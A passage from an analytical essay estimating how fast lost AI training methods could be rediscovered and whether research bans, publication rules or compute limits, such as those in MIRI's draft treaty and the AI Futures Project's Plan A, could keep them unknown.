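The experiment is to reward a chatbot for right answers to one set of problems and then test it on another. It works only if the chatbot already succeeds sometimes. If its chance of solving a problem is p, the chance that a group of 16 attempts includes at least one success is:

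1 − (1 − p)¹⁶

When p is 5 per cent, the model can learn from 56 per cent of the problems, but when p is 0.1 per cent, it can learn from under 2 per cent. A team with a weak model could therefore run the right experiment and reasonably conclude that the idea was useless. The method depends on scale because people must first pay for a model that is good enough to learn from it.

DeepSeek and Moonshot published their methods for training reasoning models about four months after OpenAI announced o1-preview, but OpenAI had told them to try reinforcement learning. If people remembered only that reasoning models had existed, two months to a year seems a reasonable estimate for rediscovering the method. If they had forgotten even that, it might take six months to three years. DeepSeek had published its reinforcement learning algorithm before it saw o1-preview, so at least one company was already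 close.

| Method erased | Main surviving clues | If people remember that it worked | If nobody remembers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | The adjoint method and the chain rule | A few weeks to 2 years | 2 to 10 years |
| Transformer | Attention, graph neural networks and current chips | 6 months to 3 years | 1 to 5 years |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | Strong chatbots and reinforcement learning for games | 2 months to 1 year | 6 months to 3 years |

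These ranges are judgements, and they assume that researchers publish freely and can afford the experiments. They cover the time until someone has a working version, excluding the time companies would need to retrain all their models. They also apply to three methods that many people would badly want back. An obscure method could easily stay lost for decades if its chance of being reinvented were the 2 to 3 per cent a year that Clancy derived for ordinary papers.

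### A thousand teams with the same blind spot

The short ranges depend heavily on having many searchers. As an illustration, suppose 1,000 teams each have a 0.1 per cent chance of finding a lost method in a year. If they search independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 63 per cent

After five years the chance is over 99 per cent, even though any one team would almost certainly have failed.

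If there is a 90 per cent chance that all the teams share an assumption that rules the method out, the chance of success in the first year falls to about 6 per cent. If they do share it, and the field has a 10 per cent chance of abandoning it each year, the average wait is roughly eleven years instead of one or two.

Real teams would fall somewhere between these cases. Today's researchers use much the same chips, software and tests, and many learned from the same courses. This similarity would do little to hinder them in rediscovering the transformer, which suits their equipment. It could seriously hinder them in rediscovering a method like capsule networks, because all 1,000 teams would see the same disappointing result on the same kind of chip.

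### How much would AI agents help?

An AI agent that has read about the lost method could recall it instead of rediscovering it, so only agents that have never come across the method can count as searchers. Such agents would resemble language models trained only on old text.

This rules out much of the help that AI agents could give. Without backpropagation, nobody could train a replacement agent in the usual way, so people would have to recover the method before they had agents to help. If the transformer were forgotten, agents would have to run on older designs that need far more computation to perform as well. Agents would help most in the third case, where companies would still have strong chatbots, though without the training that made later models better at mathematics and programming.

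Agents could more easily recover a method that they did not depend on, especially if finding it meant running many similar experiments. Patel and Han report Ryan Greenblatt's remark that many past improvements in training data look like this. An automated researcher could filter the text in different ways, train a small model on each version and keep the version that worked best. If a company lost its data recipes, a few thousand agents might recover much of the recipes' value quite quickly.

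More experiments don't necessarily lead to better judgements about ideas. An automated researcher usually tests an idea by writing one program for it, and keeps the idea if the program scores well. *The Implementation Lottery* (2026) examines how much the score depends on the program. In one typical example, twelve programs for the same idea scored between 86.25 and 87.5 per cent on 160 test questions, a difference of two questions. The spread is small, but many useful refinements also produce small gains, so an agent that wrote only one program could drop a good idea because of an unlucky choice in the code. If it wrote several programs for each idea, it could test fewer ideas with the same computing budget.

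Computation could also limit how much agents speed up research. Epoch AI discusses a possible feedback loop in which agents improve AI methods and the improved methods produce better agents. The loop accelerates only if the returns to research effort are large enough, and published estimates disagree on whether they are. If the benefits of the most valuable methods appear only in large models, the supply of chips would limit what extra agents could contribute. Epoch AI considers this argument suggestive but calls the evidence for it shaky, and thinks agents might find ways around the shortage.

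Estimating how fast a forgotten method would return requires knowing how much AI agents raise each team's yearly chance of finding it. A company's measurements of how much research its agents do would not be enough, because an agent could do most of the coding and testing on known methods without ever proposing a forgotten one.

Suppose AI agents raise each team's chance of rediscovering the method within a year tenfold, from 0.1 to 1 per cent. With 1,000 independent teams, the chance that at least one succeeds rises from 63 per cent to almost 100. If there is a 90 per cent chance that all the teams share a blind spot that hides the method, the chance of success rises only from 6 to 10 per cent. Copies of one model are likely to share its blind spots, so agents could make the search more correlated if all the teams used the same few models. But a laboratory could also order a thousand agents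 to pursue approaches that its own researchers consider hopeless, which would be difficult to ask of a thousand people.

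## Would a research ban keep a method from being rediscovered?

Someone looking for a forgotten method can ask colleagues for help, rent a computer and publish the result. Most people would stop looking if it were a crime. The historical cases provide little evidence of how long a ban would delay rediscovery, because GCHQ and IBM kept their methods secret but could not stop outsiders from looking for them.

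### What the ban would cover

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have proposed such a ban. They believe superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every mental task, would cause human extinction if anyone built it with methods like today's. They want governments to prevent this, partly by controlling AI chips.

*Why a research ban?*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that controlling chips is not enough. A single 2017 paper, on the transformer, made it practical to train large language models on commercial hardware. If another breakthrough let people train powerful AI on home computers, the controls needed to stop them would be far more onerous and would fail sooner.

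In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025) cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. A limit on the size of computing clusters would therefore have to shrink at the same rate to stay as effective, or 243-fold over five years.

*Article VIII* of the draft treaty on the book's website restricts five kinds of research:

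- better methods for creating the most advanced models, including more efficient ways to develop or run them
- training methods that spread the work over many places or suit consumer hardware
- approaches to AI other than machine learning
- better ways to manufacture AI chips
- faster or more efficient chip designs

An international body would classify each activity as either banned or controlled, meaning that governments monitor it. Countries that signed could not fund, host, teach or publish banned research. The draft by Scher and colleagues is narrower, covering only research that would bring superintelligence materially closer or make the agreement harder to verify. It encourages AI research for particular purposes such as drug discovery.

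Yudkowsky and Soares concede that no law can stop scientists from thinking about algorithms in private, and that some might share results through an underground network. But they estimate that a ban on publishing clever new algorithms would deter "perhaps 99.9 percent of people" and nearly all companies, and they expect police and intelligence agencies to deal with the rest.

### From a thousand teams to one

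In the earlier illustration, 1,000 independent teams each had a 0.1 per cent chance of finding a lost method within a year, which gave a 63 per cent chance that at least one would find it. If a ban deterred 99.9 per cent of them, one team would remain, and the yearly chance would fall to 0.1 per cent. The average wait for rediscovery would rise from about a year and a half to 1,000 years.

The result depends heavily on how many people defy the ban. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, also supports restrictions but informally guesses that research effort would fall to 1 to 10 per cent of its previous level, which he calls speculative.

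| Share of teams that carry on | Teams left | Chance of success in 1 year | In 10 years | In 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 63 per cent | Over 99 per cent | Over 99 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 100 | 10 per cent | 63 per cent | 86 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 10 | 1 per cent | 10 per cent | 18 per cent |
| 0.1 per cent | 1 | 0.1 per cent | 1 per cent | 2 per cent |

A 20-year ban would very probably prevent the method from being rediscovered if only one team kept working on the problem, and would probably fail if 100 teams did. The two estimates also measure different things. Yudkowsky and Soares are guessing how many people a ban would deter from publishing, but some of those people might keep working on the problem without telling anyone.

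Whom one counts also matters. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, that the top AI conferences attract about 70,000 people, and that millions or tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. One in a thousand would be 5 of the company staff, 70 of the conference attendees, or 10,000 of ten million people with basic knowledge.

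Teams working in secret can't build on each other's work, which is a large effect in the ban's favour that the table leaves out. Suppose a method takes two steps, and each of 1,000 teams has a 0.1 per cent chance a year of managing whichever step comes next. If the first team to manage step one publishes it, all the others can start on step two, and the method takes about three years on average. If nobody publishes, one team has to manage both steps alone, and the average wait is about 40 years, even though all 1,000 teams are still searching.

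This is probably the best argument for banning publication in particular. It applies most to methods that need several new steps, and much less to a method like the transformer, since most of its parts had already been published.

### Who would carry on?

Many of the people who defied a ban could be amateurs with a lower chance of success than the average researcher, because skilled people at AI companies have good careers to lose. Scher expects rogue academics to make progress slowly, if at all, unless they find a new approach. People outside the field might find one because they are less likely to share its assumptions, and several of backpropagation's discoverers were outsiders.

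A government could do much better than any amateur because it could recruit experts, pay them well and protect them from the police. If one covert state team had a 5 per cent chance of finding the method each year, it would be as likely to succeed as about 51 of the ordinary teams combined, and would have a 64 per cent chance of succeeding within 20 years. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, then secretly ran a weapons programme with tens of thousands of staff for about two decades.

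AI agents could replace many of the people a ban removed. Scher expects them to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. Anyone with a capable model can copy it and run it on a few chips. If a covert team's agents matched 100 independent teams, the yearly chance of rediscovery would return to about 10 per cent, but copies of one model would probably contribute less because they share blind spots. Scher suggests trying to prevent anyone from developing models that can do AI research, for example by limiting code to 5 per cent of training data, but notes that nobody can currently establish an upper limit on what a model can do.

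Scher lists 28 ways to enforce restrictions and thinks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would be the most effective at finding covert projects. A secret programme needs staff, and governments could offer rewards to anyone who reports it and asylum to the informant's family. He worries most about data centres unknown to inspectors. Barnett found that many methods take only a few chips to develop, and Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small.

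Finally, a ban does not erase research that has already been published. A covert team would start with the transformer and backpropagation, which it could look up in existing papers and textbooks. The calculation therefore applies only to a method that has somehow been lost or that nobody has discovered yet.

### Would inspectors recognise a banned discovery?

A ban on neural network research in 1960 might have stopped Rosenblatt and Widrow, who did not find backpropagation. It would not have stopped Kelley, who was planning flight paths, or Linnainmaa, who was studying rounding errors, because neither was working on AI. The ban would have covered Werbos's later attempt to apply the method to neural networks, but by then the mathematics would have been in print.

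Article IX of the draft treaty covers such cases. Governments would have to keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and set up a secure way to report and contain "inadvertent discoveries". But a researcher can report a discovery only after noticing that it matters to AI.

Supporters of research bans often point to nuclear weapons. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about designing them secret by default, no matter who produced it. This rule is known as "born secret". Three features made nuclear secrets easier to protect than AI methods.

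Some nuclear designs had few substitutes, so keeping one secret could add years to a rival's work. But AI researchers often have several ways to do the same job. For example, DeepSeek had two workable training algorithms, so banning either would have left the other available.

Nuclear secrets were also easy to identify. A censor could look for the critical mass of plutonium or a technique for separating isotopes. An AI method can be harder to recognize because it may be a few lines of algebra much like those in a paper on weather forecasting.

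Nuclear weapons need mines, reactors and enrichment plants, which are hard to hide. An AI researcher may need only a few chips to find a method, though training a leading model with it takes a very large data centre. The comparison with nuclear weapons therefore fits the use of AI methods much better than their discovery. Even nuclear secrecy did not stop newcomers at Livermore from working out a credible bomb design.

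### Is an algorithm protected speech?

In the United States, a ban on publication would have to comply with the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Signing a treaty would not remove this requirement, because a treaty cannot override the Constitution.

American courts have considered a similar question about encryption, which the government long treated as a weapon in its export rules. In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein, a student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption algorithm and its source code, the form of a program that people write and read. The State Department told him he needed an arms exporter's licence. He sued, and in 1996 a federal court in California ruled that source code is speech.

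Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website, which counted as exporting them. Officials let him export a printed textbook chapter containing such code but said he might need a licence for the same chapter in electronic form. In *Junger v. Daley*, a federal appeals court ruled that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas (Martin, 2000).

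That ruling had limits. The court held that judges should also consider what the code does, and that national security can outweigh free speech if the government shows that the harm is real and that the restriction would reduce it. Because the government had just relaxed the export rules, the court sent the case back to a lower court without deciding whether they met this test.

A recent case about guns set a clearer limit. In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to give unlicensed people computer code for 3D-printing a firearm (*Is Code Protected Speech?*, 2026). Defense Distributed, a company that publishes such files, challenged the law. In February 2026, a different appeals court ruled in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (Krause, 2026) that the company had not supplied enough facts to show that the First Amendment covered its files. The court accepted that some code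 is protected but excluded "purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use" (opinion reproduced in the company's *Application for Extension*, 2026).

The Third Circuit refused in April to rehear the case (Knapp, 2026, *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*). In August the company asked the Supreme Court to hear it. *Petition and Appendix Volume 1 of 2* (Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation, 2026) argues that appeals courts now disagree about when the First Amendment covers code.

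A research paper that explains a new training algorithm is much more clearly a form of expression than a file for 3D-printing a pistol. A government would probably need strong evidence of danger to ban the paper. It might more easily restrict a file of model weights, which people run but seldom read.

The US government already restricts some technical publications. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, it can forbid inventors to disclose or even use their inventions, and it has issued hundreds of such orders for cryptography patents. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the "born secret" rule, which treats information about nuclear weapons as classified from the moment it is created, is constitutional. It might have done so after the government tried to stop a magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb in 1979, but the government dropped the case.

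### Publishing everything instead

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, also wants to delay superintelligence, but would make AI research public. Its scenario *AI 2040*, released in July 2026, presents "Plan A", in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040.

Plan A treats algorithms as information, which is inherently hard to stop from spreading. It would therefore require companies to reveal their research, and governments could agree to ban anything they disliked. Companies would also have less reason to race for new algorithms if they could not keep them secret. The governments would try to get most progress from larger training runs, and would steer research towards methods that are hard to pass on, such as huge collections of training tasks. Plan A acknowledges that any new approach to AI would go straight to covert projects, and that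 nobody could undo this.

Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* supports research transparency because people "could learn what's scary and stop doing that". Openness would also help the public judge how dangerous AI is, which would be harder if researchers could go to prison for discussing it. If two rival governments supervised the research together in secret, both would know any very efficient algorithm it produced, and either could use it without telling the other.

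Critics reply that the published discoveries might include a dangerous algorithm. The two-step calculation supports this objection, since publication let 1,000 teams finish in about three years instead of about 40. Plan A is a reasonable way to find out quickly what researchers have discovered, but it would do little to keep a lost method unknown, because anyone who found it would have to tell everyone else.

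The plan could also leave a lot of computing power idle. *Additional research for Plan A* reports Tom Davidson's criticism that these chips would be "dry tinder", because companies could quickly switch them to AI research if the agreement collapsed. The post suggests a version that mainly limits computation instead of algorithms, which it says would be easier to enforce.

### First discovery, rediscovery and use

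A government might want to prevent a method's first discovery, its rediscovery, or its use. A ban could fail at one of these and succeed at another.

Yudkowsky and Soares mainly want to prevent first discoveries, because they fear algorithms that nobody has found yet. The evidence on multiple discoveries suggests that stopping one researcher achieves little if many others are pursuing the same idea, but a ban would stop most of them at once, and the lists of multiple discoveries include no test of that. Researchers would also not know whether the method they were looking for existed, which would discourage them even without a ban.

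The evidence suggests that a well-known method would be hard to suppress even if every description of it vanished, because people would remember that it had worked. A handful of people rediscovered public-key cryptography within about five years without knowing it was possible. However, they were free to talk to each other and publish, which researchers hiding from the police under a ban could not do.

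We can learn almost nothing from multiple discoveries about whether people can be prevented from using a method. Limits on large computing clusters could do far more to prevent use than limits on ideas. Scher and colleagues propose prohibiting anyone from keeping more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, together outside a monitored facility. At full speed, 16 H100s could repeat the original transformer experiments in under an hour, so the limit would not stop someone from rediscovering the transformer and testing a small version. But training DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, which would take the same 16 chips eight years.

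The owner of a hidden cluster would therefore want to use a large, monitored one. Scher proposes that inspectors or their software review the code for training runs on monitored chips and look for unfamiliar methods. Someone who had secretly discovered a better algorithm could then use it only by revealing it or by building a large data centre that nobody noticed. The limits would also make it harder to discover methods that need large experiments.

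Restrictions can limit a method's use even when they don't prevent its discovery. Export rules on encryption did not stop Diffie, Hellman and the MIT team from discovering public-key cryptography in the 1970s, but in the 1990s the rules led American companies to sell weaker encryption abroad.

Limits on clusters would become less effective if algorithms kept improving. If they improved threefold each year, then after four years 16 chips could train a model as good as R1 in about five weeks, rather than the eight years it would take without the improvement. This is why MIRI's researchers want to restrict algorithms as well as chips. If a ban only slowed the improvement to 1.5-fold a year, the same training would still take about a year and a half after four years, even if several covert teams had rediscovered older methods in the meantime.
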